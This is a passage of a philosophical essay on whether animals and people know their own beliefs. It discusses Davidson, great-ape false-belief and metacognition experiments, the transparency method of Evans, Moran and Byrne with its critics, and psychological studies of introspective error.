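Davidson argues that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs. He gives the example of believing there is a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket, and being surprised to find no coin. He thinks he can be surprised only if he notices a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so surprise requires a belief about a belief. He also thinks that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise.

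Davidson's case that a creature needs language to have the idea of objective truth relies on what happens when two people talk about the same thing. If one says that the cat is in the oak and the other says that it is in the maple, each can see that where the cat is doesn't depend on either of their opinions. Davidson admitted that he couldn't prove that this is the only way to arrive at the idea of objective truth, but he didn't know how else a creature could do it.

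If the argument succeeds, a creature must have some understanding of its own beliefs to have any at all. The small child who goes to the biscuit tin would then have no beliefs, whereas most philosophers would say she has beliefs but no opinions about them. This is weaker than self-intimation, because a person could have the concept of belief and still fail to notice some of her beliefs.

Davidson's remark about surprise seems to be the weakest part of his argument. If the dog loses interest in the oak, sniffs about and runs to the maple, it has replaced one belief about the cat with another, and it is hard to see why it also needs a belief about its earlier belief. Davidson could say that the dog is only startled, and that real surprise involves the thought "I was wrong", but then he needs a further reason to think that a believer must be capable of real surprise. Ramsey's chicken can be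 mistaken, and could correct its mistake, without thinking about mistakes.

Dogs and thermostats both correct themselves, and a defender of Davidson might reply that nobody thinks a thermostat has beliefs. But a thermostat can use the temperature reading for only one thing. A dog that has found out where the cat is can chase it, wait for it or keep away from it, depending on what else the dog believes and wants. In this respect the dog is much closer to Price's believer, who adds a premise to her stock and reasons from it.

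Young children present a different difficulty for Davidson. In the standard test of understanding false belief, a child has to predict what a mistaken person will do, and children generally pass only after the age of four. Three-year-olds who fail can talk at length about where their toys are. If having the concept of belief means being able to pass the test, Davidson has to say that these children believe nothing. If it means something less demanding, animals might have the concept too, and experiments could refute his claim that it requires language.

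### Apes that expect someone else's mistake

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) adapted a test psychologists designed for infants. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and used an eye-tracker to record where each animal looked. The films featured a fight between a man and a person in a King Kong suit to keep the apes interested.

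In one film, Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes while a man watches. After the man leaves, Kong moves the stone to the other box and then takes it away. The man returns and reaches towards a point between the boxes, giving no sign of which he will choose. In another version, the man sees Kong move the stone and misses only its removal. An ape watching the film should look at the box where the man last saw the stone if it expects him to act on his false belief. Because the stone is gone, the ape can't get this right by looking at where the stone really is. A second film uses the same plot, but Kong hides in one of two haystacks.

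In the haystack film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first at the one where the man wrongly expected to find Kong. This is only weak evidence, since apes looking at random would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In the film with the boxes, 17 of 22 did so, and random looking would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in fifty. The evidence from the 29 apes that took part in both experiments was stronger still.

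An ape could succeed, however, by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about what the man believes. Krupenye and colleagues accepted that this is possible in principle for every test of this design. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore gave 47 apes a close look at a new cloth barrier (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, 2019). The barrier was opaque for some apes and see-through for the others, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind the barrier while Kong moves the stone and takes it away. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque had reason to think the man did not see this.

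| Film | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where a mistaken man would search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks (2016) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Boxes (2016) | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| Barrier, opaque (2019) | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Barrier, see-through (2019) | 24 | 17 | 6 |

In the 2019 study, the two groups' first looks did not differ significantly. But over the six seconds of the man's reach, apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the stone, while the others showed no significant preference. Kano and colleagues argue that looking time is the steadier measure, and they found the same pattern in looking times from the matching condition of the earlier study. Their argument is reasonable, but the earlier study had relied on first looks, so the two experiments support each other less firmly than they would if both measures had agreed.

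The method is also in some doubt. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* describes two failed attempts to repeat the original result with two- and three-year-old children. Apes had also failed earlier tests in which they had to choose food. They did better in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, which measured how they helped a person rather than where they looked.

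If we take the looking times at face value, the apes used their own experience of the barrier to work out what the man could see. A rule about where people search can't easily explain this, because all the apes watched the same film. But they may have been thinking only about whether he had a clear line of sight. They may also have kept track of where he last came across the stone without thinking that he believed anything. Kano and colleagues suggest testing whether apes can anticipate mistakes about what an object is, since keeping track of its last known place wouldn't be enough for that.

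On any of these explanations, the ape remembers what happened to a stone it can no longer see, and combines this with what it knows about people. Most dispositionalists and interpretationists would count that as good evidence of belief. It is less certain that the ape also has the concept of belief. If it does, Davidson was wrong to think that the concept requires language. If it only keeps track of where people last saw things, the ape is not a counterexample to his claim, though it may still have beliefs.

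### Monkeys that decline a test

An ape might think about other people's beliefs without ever thinking about its own. Psychologists looking for this kind of self-awareness call it "metacognition", the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, warns that an animal can seem to know its own mind when it is relying on evidence that an observer could use equally well. If a colleague asks a psychologist whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her own memory, which nobody else can do. If a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, she can infer from her training that she could, and the friend could make the same inference.

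He illustrates the difficulty with a dolphin that J. D. Smith and colleagues trained in the 1990s. It pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for a lower one. It could also press a third paddle to exchange the trial for an easy one, and it did so mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz and it was likely to make mistakes. The dolphin seemed to know when it was unsure, but it may instead have learned that tones near that pitch seldom earned a reward, or it may have been responding to its own hesitation.

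Hampton's experiment with rhesus monkeys, from 2001, was designed to exclude these explanations:

1. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others.
2. On some trials, it could choose at the end of the delay whether to take the test. If it took the test and was right, it got a favourite food. If it declined, it got a less attractive food for certain.
3. On other trials, it had to take the test.

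The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, so they were declining tests when their memory was poor. They declined more often after longer delays, and they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown them no picture. They had to decide before they saw the test, so they couldn't have been reacting to their own hesitation over it, and the pictures changed every day, so they couldn't have learned which ones to avoid. There were only two monkeys, and one of them did not show the expected pattern in one case. But *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, lists several later experiments in which monkeys also tended to decline after long delays or when they had seen no picture.

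Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were probably relying on something only they had access to. He points out that this could be very simple. A monkey might detect that it has *some* memory of a picture without being aware of what the memory is. That would be a kind of self-monitoring, but far less than believing that one believes something.

The experiment also doesn't show that monkeys can be mistaken about their own beliefs. Monkeys sometimes took a test and chose the wrong picture, and we might say that they thought they remembered when they didn't. But "remember", like "know", is factive. The monkey's answer was wrong because of which picture it had seen, just as Anna was wrong about knowing because the bank was shut. To show that the monkey was mistaken about what it *believed*, Hampton would have needed independent evidence of which picture it believed it had seen, and the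 obvious evidence is the picture it chose.

### Changing one's mind

Other experiments examine whether animals understand that they could be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid food under one of two cups. After a chimpanzee had chosen a cup, they offered to exchange whatever was under it for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted more often when they couldn't see where the food went. They also used what they learned about the other cup, which suggests that they can reason from "it's under one of these" and "it isn't under that one" without language.

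The chimpanzees' behaviour has a simpler explanation than the one in the title, which credits them with recognising something about their guesses. Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, not the strength of a feeling, because we have hardly any feelings about what we take for granted. A chimpanzee that exchanges its cup for a small, certain reward is less prepared to act on its belief that the food is in the cup, so that belief is weak. It can be weak without the chimpanzee thinking about it. Ramsey suspected that even people who say how strongly they believe something are often judging how they would act, so they may rely on looking inward less than they seem to.

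In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* describes the first experiment. A chimpanzee heard something rattle when an experimenter shook one of two boxes, and then chose a box. Next, it saw into the other box through a glass pane and chose again. Other trials gave the same evidence in the reverse order.

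The order matters because a chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would change its choice whether that clue was stronger or weaker. Schleihauf and colleagues found that the chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old, and to keep it when the new evidence was weaker. This makes it very natural to say that they believed the food was in one box and then came to believe it was in the other. The finding doesn't show that they thought about their beliefs, since the stronger clue may simply have influenced them more.

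The study also tested the chimpanzees with evidence that undercut earlier evidence, which ScienceAlert calls "second-order evidence about the evidence". This kind of evidence is more revealing. Suppose a chimpanzee chooses a box because it rattled, then finds that a pebble made the noise. It has learned only that the rattling was no sign of food, not that the food is somewhere else. If it remembered its conclusion but had forgotten the reason for it, the pebble would give it no cause to change its mind. So a chimpanzee that does change its mind must have kept some connection between what it heard and what it expected.

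Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "metacognitively", in a reflective process. This explanation is possible, and it would mean that chimpanzees have much of the understanding that Davidson reserved for speakers. But the chimpanzee may be thinking only about the box. If it thinks the rattling comes from food, and then sees that a pebble made the noise, it can stop expecting food without considering what it believed or why. We would often describe a person in the same way. A man who hears a noise downstairs and thinks it is a burglar can change his mind when he sees the cat, without reflecting on his reasons for the earlier belief.

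Other animals have done less well at discounting misleading evidence. Blakey and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, let two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watch two people indicate where a reward was, one always correctly and the other only half the time. When both people then used a new gesture, neither the children nor the animals were selective about whom to trust. Few people would deny that the children, who had presumably begun to talk, had beliefs about where the reward was, so a dog's failure on the same test is poor evidence that it has no beliefs.

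## Finding out what one believes by looking at the world, from Evans in 1982 to today

A chimpanzee that stops expecting food when it sees the pebble may be thinking only about the box, not about its own beliefs. According to the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans, people who want to know what they believe usually think about the outside world too. In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982, two years after his death, he imagined being asked whether he thought there would be a third world war. He said he would have to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if he were asked whether there will be one. He would think about armies and alliances, for example.

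"Must" is too strong, because people can also infer what they believe from what they remember saying. Conlan, Merlo and Wright add in *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) that someone could reasonably reply that she has never thought about the question and has no view. Most philosophers accept only that people *can* usually find out what they believe by looking at the world, which is called the transparency method. The method helps with Wittgenstein's objection to Ryle. If a woman looks at the sky rather than at her own behaviour to find out whether she believes it will rain, she has no use for the phrase "I seem to believe it".

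It is puzzling that people can find out what they believe by looking at the world, because whether it will rain is a different question from whether someone believes it will. In a passage quoted in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, the American philosopher Richard Moran asked what right he had to think that his reflection on the reasons in favour of a claim had anything to do with what he actually believed about it. Without a reply, he said, he had no right to answer a question about his belief by thinking about the weather.

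### Making up one's mind

Moran's own reply, published in 2001, starts from the fact that a person can use the same words to raise two different questions. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may be trying to identify a longing she already has, or she may be looking at a menu and still choosing. Moran calls the attempt to identify an existing state of mind theoretical and the attempt to make up one's mind deliberative.

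Suppose a juror asks herself, "Do I believe he is guilty?" If she is deliberating, she is asking what to believe, and she answers by weighing the evidence against the defendant. When she concludes that he is guilty, she has made up her mind, and she can say "I believe he is guilty" without any evidence about herself. She knows what she believes much as a diner who has just chosen the fish knows what she will order. In saying that she believes he is guilty, she commits herself to the claim that he is, rather than predicting how she will behave.

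*Habituation and First-Person Authority* (Webber 2015) sets out how this is supposed to explain a believer's authority. The juror makes a single judgement, which she can express either as "he is guilty" or as "I believe he is guilty", and the judgement ordinarily causes her to have the belief. Her deliberation settles only her own mind, so she has this authority only over her own beliefs. Moran thinks that someone who had to rely entirely on evidence about herself would lack something important even if she were always right, because she could not treat her mind as hers to make up.

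He illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the man treats his resolution as a fact about himself and asks how far he can rely on it, he remembers all the earlier resolutions he broke. The resolution has force only while he stands by it, and he has already begun to waver if he looks to his own psychology for reassurance. Moran thinks something similar is true of belief. A woman who needs to cite her belief that it's raining as evidence of rain isn't yet convinced that it's raining. This is a good explanation of Wittgenstein's remark that one can't mistrust one's own belief.

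Byrne objects that Moran has considered too few examples. People often know what they believe about things they settled long ago. A man who knows he believes Obama was born in Hawaii doesn't weigh any evidence, but just recalls where Obama was born. Moran can accept this, since he never said that every belief starts with deliberation, only that a belief must remain open to it. If someone produced a birth certificate naming another place, the man would have to decide whether to trust it.

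It is harder to explain why the juror should be *right* about her belief. In later papers Moran said that the juror is entitled to assume that her reasons for and against the defendant's guilt determine what she believes. According to *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, Moran also allows that this assumption is often false, and when it is, a friend who has watched the juror closely may be a better judge of what she believes than she is. The juror would also need to know what her reasons are, and that self-knowledge would need explaining too. The strength of the first objection depends on how often the assumption fails, since it could fail often and still hold much more often than not.

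Webber doubts that a new judgement normally removes an old attitude that conflicts with it. A woman who has long wanted an academic career may decide, for good reasons, to give it up. Later she may envy a friend who stayed, while still thinking she made the right decision. Webber's case is strongest for desires like hers, which have shaped a person's choices for a long time, and he extends it to beliefs more cautiously. If he is right about beliefs, the juror could decide that the defendant is innocent and still believe he is guilty.

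Moran explains well why other people hold the juror to what she says she believes. But the juror could be committed to the man's innocence without having all the tendencies that usually go with believing he is innocent, as Bilgrami also recognised. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler (2018) defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification, against the charge that this makes people mere spectators of their own minds.

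### Byrne's rule

Alex Byrne, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a simpler answer. Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, take opposite sides, and Byrne argues there that people infer what they believe from how they take the world to be. He expresses the method as a rule:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

If a friend asks a woman whether she believes that it's raining, she can follow the rule in two steps.

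1. She tries to find out whether it is raining. She sees water running down the window and concludes that it is.
2. From "it is raining", she concludes that she believes it is raining.

Her conclusion in the second step must be true, because nobody can draw a conclusion from "it is raining" without believing that it is raining. (Byrne admits that she might stop believing it in the instant between the two steps, but thinks we can ignore this.) Her conclusion is true even if the water came from a window cleaner's hose. In that case she has only *tried* to follow the rule, because its condition isn't met, but she still believes that it's raining and is right to think that she does. Byrne therefore calls the inference "strongly self-verifying".

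Anna can make a similar inference about knowledge, from "the bank is open" to "I know that the bank is open", but it is less secure because its conclusion is false if the bank is shut. Byrne can therefore explain the asymmetry that Wittgenstein noticed without supposing that Anna has better access to her beliefs than to her knowledge.

The rule also explains why the method doesn't work for finding out what other people believe. If Anna inferred from "the bank is open" that her brother believes it is, she would often be wrong. To follow the rule, she needs only the concept of belief and the abilities she already uses to find out about banks and weather, not an inner sense, so even a language model might in principle follow it.

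### An inference that "could hardly be worse"

Inferring that one believes something from the fact that it is true looks like dreadful reasoning. Countless truths have never occurred to anyone, so a claim's truth is hardly any evidence that a particular person believes it. Byrne himself says the inference "could hardly be worse", Boyle has called it "mad", and Conlan and colleagues call it "terrible".

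The inference looks even worse when the premise is false and the person had no good reason to accept it. In an example from André Gallois, who described the inference in the 1990s, a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so. He plainly knows that he believes it. But on Byrne's account he has inferred this from "I will meet a beautiful stranger", which is false and baseless, and people don't usually gain knowledge by reasoning from such premises.

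Byrne replies that such reasoning usually fails to produce knowledge because it makes people right only by luck. A man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is. One explanation is that he falsely assumed the clock was working. Byrne prefers another, that he could easily have been wrong, since he would have been if he had looked ten minutes later. The fortune-teller's client, by contrast, couldn't easily have inferred that he had his belief about the stranger without having it, however foolish the belief was.

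Byrne concedes that this doesn't prove that the man *knows* what he believes, because a belief can be safe from error without being knowledge. A man who believed a theorem only because he liked the sound of it couldn't easily have believed something false, since theorems can't be false, but he wouldn't know that it was true. In his defence, Byrne says he is describing a method people already use, not recommending a new one. He thinks we should presume that the method gives them knowledge unless someone finds a compelling reason why it can't.

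Byrne's critics think his inference differs from ordinary ones in several ways, which *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* collects. People who infer that the streets are wet because it's raining can draw the same inference within a supposition, as in "suppose it's raining; then the streets are wet", but nobody says "suppose it's raining; then I believe that it is". Wittgenstein drew attention to much the same contrast. People are also normally no better justified in a conclusion than in the premise it rests on, but a client who believes a fortune-teller is much better justified in thinking that he believes her than in believing her. His conclusion is true because he has *accepted* the premise, not because of anything the premise states.

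These differences make it doubtful that the step is an inference in the ordinary sense. But Byrne could stop calling it an inference and keep most of his account, since the step would be just as reliable if people took it without treating p as a reason. Conlan and colleagues consider this option and reply that we would then have to explain what leads people from one thought to the other. If the answer is a special mechanism that detects beliefs, Byrne's account loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

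They also argue that nobody follows Byrne's rule. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't. Whichever is true, the rule seems to require us to believe that we believe it, yet we don't, and we see no fault in this. They admit that this objection may sound "daft", and it does seem to prove too much. Byrne compares his rule to "if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door", and someone can follow that rule without feeling at fault for missing a bell that rang while she was out. They foresee the reply that Byrne's rule applies only when someone has found out that p. They think she would then have to keep track of what she has found out, which already involves knowing her own mind. But a woman who hears the doorbell can go to the door without first noting that she has heard it, and it isn't obvious why following Byrne's rule should require more.

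Gallois tried to defend the inference by arguing that anyone who never made it would have a deeply irrational view of the world. He imagined a creationist who comes to accept evolution but has never noticed what he believed. According to Gallois, the man can't recall that yesterday he *believed* life was six thousand years old, so he will recall that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he now thinks. Byrne answers that the man will recall neither and will have changed his mind without noticing, as an animal does. This seems right, and it also counts against Davidson's claim that the dog must think about its earlier belief to be surprised.

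Byrne extended his account to desires, intentions and sensations in a 2018 book. In *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (2026), he responds to the main objections of four critics, but leaves aside the alternative account of self-knowledge that Dorit Bar-On and Drew Johnson have sketched.

### No step at all

Other philosophers try to avoid the puzzle by denying that people move from a thought about the world to a thought about themselves. Boyle holds that believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state. On his view, when the woman at the window says that she believes it's raining, she makes explicit something she already tacitly knew. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* describes how Boyle has since developed this into a general view of self-awareness as an essential feature of the human mind, not just another topic in the theory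 of knowledge.

This is a strong form of self-intimation, and Boyle accepts the consequence that whenever a belief is inaccessible to consciousness, the person still knows about it, but that knowledge is inaccessible too. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* finds this deeply counterintuitive, because people seem to discover, to their surprise, beliefs they had no idea they held. Its own proposal concerns mental acts rather than lasting states. When someone sets out to recall what her doctor said, she is aware that she is recalling it and not imagining it. Judging can be deliberate in the same way. So when the woman considers the weather in order to say what she believes, she may perform one mental act that is both a judgement that it's raining and a statement about herself. If so, she doesn't move from one thought to another, and we needn't look for a respectable inference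 to justify the move.

The proposal is attractive for the moment when she makes up her mind. But it ties her statement to an act of judging, which leaves open whether she is also right about a belief she had before the act and will have after it.

### Wiggling toes and bicycles on the moon

Gertler's main objection to the transparency method concerns this gap between judging and believing. She compares Byrne's rule with another: "If you're wiggling your toes, believe that your toes are now wiggling." Someone could apply this rule by trying to wiggle her toes and, if she succeeded, concluding that they were wiggling. Her conclusion would be true, but if a friend had asked whether her toes were *already* wiggling, she wouldn't have answered his question. Someone who goes to the window to find out whether she already believes that it's raining makes the same mistake.

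Byrne answers in a footnote that he never proposed to discover what someone believed at an earlier time by examining evidence later. A person who has already made up her mind about something need only recall it. When someone asks Gertler whether she believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, she remembers that it is, and by Byrne's rule she can conclude that she believes it.

She therefore considers a belief that nobody could recall. Most adults, it seems natural to say, believe that there are no bicycles on the moon, although hardly any of them have thought about it. They believe it only in the sense that they would quickly agree if someone raised the matter, without needing any new evidence. A man can use the method to find out that he believes it, as follows:

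1. He asks himself whether there are any bicycles on the moon. He can't remember the answer, since he has never considered it.
2. He draws on things he already knows. Nobody lives there, and astronauts would hardly take bicycles to a place where gravity is too weak for cycling.
3. He judges that there are none.
4. He concludes that he believes there are none, and he is right that he believed it all along.

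This works only if he keeps to what he already knows at the second step. If he phones a space agency for a list of everything astronauts have left behind, he may form a belief he didn't have when the question came up. But Evans said that we answer by using *whatever* procedure we have for finding out whether p, and for many questions our usual procedure is to go and look. So Gertler concludes that the man must look inward, at the information stored in his mind. She compares him to a diner whose companion asks whether she can see, in the mirror on the wall, who is sitting behind her. The diner is interested in the person behind her, but she has to look at the mirror, because turning round wouldn't tell her whether she can see that person in it.

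Gertler is right that Evans's formula needs a restriction, but it is less clear that a person who observes it is looking inward. A student in a closed-book examination may use only what she already knows, but when she writes about the causes of the First World War, she is thinking about Serbia, not herself. Gertler accepts that the man isn't thinking about his evidence *as* his evidence. She argues that he must still be able to tell information he already had from information he has just acquired, but he can usually do that by not looking for new information.

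Conlan and colleagues make a related point about convictions that never rested on any inquiry. A mother may be certain that her son is innocent even though the police caught him stealing. They argue that when she says she believes in his innocence, she is attending to an opinion she has already formed, not to anything in the world that bears on it. She would surely say that she was thinking about her son, but her answer doesn't depend on anything she could learn by looking at him. Looking outward therefore seems to explain little of how she knows what she believes.

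The method can also mislead people about beliefs that are well founded. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks what she thinks the future holds, she starts to consider the evidence. Schroeder's poor financial prospects come to mind because she happens to be worried about money, and she answers that she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler bases the case loosely on a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who noted that people asked to explain their feelings about a partner tend to give reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words. Such reasons may not be typical of what caused the feelings. People also often change their attitudes to fit the reasons they have given, so Lucy may really stop believing that she will marry Schroeder because someone asked her whether she did. (Gertler also discusses a man whose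 superstition about spilt salt survives his own judgement that it is nonsense.)

### How judging is related to believing

All this would matter much less if judgements and beliefs nearly always went together. Defining belief in terms of judgement is one way to ensure that they do. The philosopher Declan Smithies takes believing something to be a disposition to judge that it is true when one considers it. A critic in the Brains blog's *Book Symposium* (2021) calls this view unorthodox. It would make the method very reliable, since a person can trigger a disposition to judge by considering the matter. But it leaves out most of what Ryle included in belief. A skater who judged that the ice was thin whenever he thought about it, but never skated warily or felt surprised when it held, would count as a full believer. So would the insurance salesman if he judged that his policy was the best whenever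 he considered it, whatever he told his brother.

One can also argue that judging produces believing, without changing the definition. *Transparency, Moore's Paradox, and the Concept of Belief* (2025) argues that conscious judgements give rise to occurrent beliefs, and uses this thesis to support the transparency method and to explain Moore's paradox. If that is correct, the man who judges that it's raining believes it at that moment, and he would be wrong to add that he doesn't. But Conlan and colleagues point out that a judgement may not "stick", in which case the occurrent belief never becomes a lasting one.

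A more modest view is that a judgement *justifies* a person in saying that she believes something, without guaranteeing that she does. Nico Silins has defended a view of this kind, and *Speaking Sense* (Gregory 2024) starts from it to develop a hybrid account of how people justify such statements. Silins's view fits the examples well. Lucy is justified in saying that she doubts she will marry Schroeder, because that is what she has just concluded, but she may be wrong about what she has believed for years.

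*Self-knowledge and the capacity to judge* (2025) argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that judgement and belief are related in only one way. It claims that our capacity to judge has two functions, so that there are two relations between judgement and belief, and that this resolves the puzzle about transparency. The juror's case shows why one relation might not be enough. When she reaches a verdict, she forms a belief by judging, but when she repeats the verdict to a friend a week later, her judgement expresses a belief she already has. In the first case she could go wrong because her verdict may not last, and in the second because she may mistake a fresh opinion for her old one.

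### Eighty per cent sure of rain

In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Weng Hong Tang, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, raises a difficulty that would remain even if judgements always became beliefs. He asks how people could use the method to find out how *strongly* they believe something. A woman may know that she is about 80 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow. But it will either rain or not, and neither outcome corresponds to being 80 per cent confident.

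She might ask how likely rain is. But if "it's 80 per cent likely to rain" only means "I'm 80 per cent confident that it will rain", she has just asked about her own confidence in different words. So she has to ask about a kind of likelihood that doesn't depend on her. Tang considers the usual candidates and finds that, for each, a sensible person's answer about the world can differ from her confidence.

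| What she asks about | Example | Her answer | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often such things happen | The universe began with the Big Bang | Always or never, since it could happen only once | 80% |
| The objective chance | A coin with either two heads or two tails will land heads | 0 or 1, but she doesn't know which | 50% |
| How far her evidence supports it | A complicated mathematical statement is true | 0 or 1, but she doesn't know which | Fairly high |

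Evidential support is the most promising candidate, because it gives the right result for the Big Bang and the coin. Besides the mathematical statement, Tang has two everyday cases against it. In one, someone became 80 per cent confident of something because a fairly reliable person told him. He has since forgotten who told him, and his confidence has faded to 70 per cent. He can't work out that figure from his evidence, because he no longer has any. In the other, a trainee doctor can't tell what the evidence about a patient's tumour indicates. A senior doctor hurries past and comments on it, but a noise keeps him from hearing whether she says the tumour is "very likely" or "very unlikely" to be benign. He is now fairly sure that the evidence points strongly one way or the other, but he is still only 50 per cent confident that the tumour is benign.

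A defender of the method might suggest that he average the two likelihoods, but he would then have to know one of his degrees of confidence to calculate another. The weights in the average measure how confident he is about what the senior doctor said. If he weights 95 per cent and 5 per cent equally, he gets ½ × 95 + ½ × 5 = 50 per cent, which matches his confidence about the tumour. He would do better to ask what odds he would accept on the tumour's being benign, since that question is about bets and not about himself, but he would no longer be looking only at the tumour.

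Byrne also has a rule for confidence, which says that someone who believes something, and whose belief has good credentials, should believe that she holds it with high confidence. Another rule covers the absence of belief, and says that someone who is badly placed to know whether something is so should believe that she doesn't believe it. For example, a woman who is nowhere near New Delhi and has read no news from there can conclude that she has no belief about whether it is raining there. Neither rule guarantees that the resulting belief is true. The woman might have picked up an opinion about the rain without a good source, in which case she would be wrong to conclude that she has none.

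Conlan and colleagues think this counts against Byrne, because people seem to know what they don't believe, and how confident they are, just as well as they know what they believe. Byrne accepts the difference, at least where a person has no belief, and he is probably right to. A woman who says "I believe it" has just had the thought that makes her statement true, or something very close to it. If she says "I don't believe it", she is relying on not having found such a thought, and she may have missed it. This is a further reason to trust people more when they say they believe something than when they say they don't, and to doubt Stalnaker's axiom that anyone who lacks a belief knows that they lack it.

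### What is left of Wittgenstein's claim

Even if Gertler is right that people who use the method learn only what they now judge, much of what Wittgenstein noticed is still true. A man who considers whether Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands and concludes that it is can't sensibly add that perhaps he doesn't believe it, because he does believe it in the sense that he has just made up his mind.

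Infallibility about belief would then survive as something close to infallibility about the judgements people reach by looking at the world. Self-intimation would be much harder to defend, because this method can't reveal a belief about a question that a person never considers, or a belief that she denies when she does consider the question.

A person could also be wrong in just the way the salesman thought he had been. If he really considered his company's policy each time he praised it, and judged each time that it was the best, he was right about each of those judgements. His mistake was to assume that they belonged to a settled belief. That assumption is usually reasonable, but a person can't check it just by considering the same question again. An engineer who has just thought about whether a bridge is safe, and says she believes it is, can hardly be mistaken about her verdict. But whether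 she will still be ready to drive across it next week depends on how well her verdicts last, and she can't find that out by thinking about the bridge.

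## When sincere words and conduct come apart

Psychologists can follow people from week to week and compare what those people say about themselves with what they do. Many of their experiments show that people are wrong about themselves in some way. It is less clear how many show that people are wrong about what they *believe*, because the mistake may instead be about why they chose something, how they feel or what they said ten minutes ago.

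### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their best-known examples, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers asked passers-by to evaluate items of clothing laid out in a row in random order. People chose the rightmost item far more often than the others, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

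Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices using general theories about why people like things, such as the theory that shoppers care about quality. An observer could apply the same theories. When a theory fits the case, the explanation is correct, but only by luck.

A shopper who says "I prefer this one because it's better made" may be wrong about the reason but right that she prefers it. So the clothing study shows that people can be mistaken about what caused a preference, not about what they believe. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. This seems fair, since there is little reason to expect people to discover by introspection that an object's position influenced them.

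Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed come closer to being about belief. In one from 1967, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sounds were fake, and never sped up when a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat. But when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no change. They may have come to think that snakes were less frightening without noticing, which would count against self-intimation. Or the question may have been too crude to detect a small change in how they felt.

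In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell studied people who had written essays against their own opinions and, as often happens, had moved towards the view they defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the essay-writers said their opinions had not changed, whereas a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. This shows error only about a past belief. The essay-writers had changed their minds without noticing, as Byrne said Gallois's creationist would.

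More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, the participants said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. On average, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a third study, about films, the figure was 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

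Morris and colleagues then showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have relied on something the observers lacked, most obviously introspection, although they may also have known things about their tastes from past experience. The choosers were less good at saying how they had combined the features. About a third gave a fully correct description for homes and just under half did for films, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

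These findings are compatible with the clothing study. The homes were described in tables, the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature. People can much more easily tell that they cared about the kitchen than that they favored the item on the right. Both studies, though, were about choosing. Participants in this one had accurate beliefs about how they chose, but nobody tested whether they were right about what they believed.

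### Defending an answer one did not give

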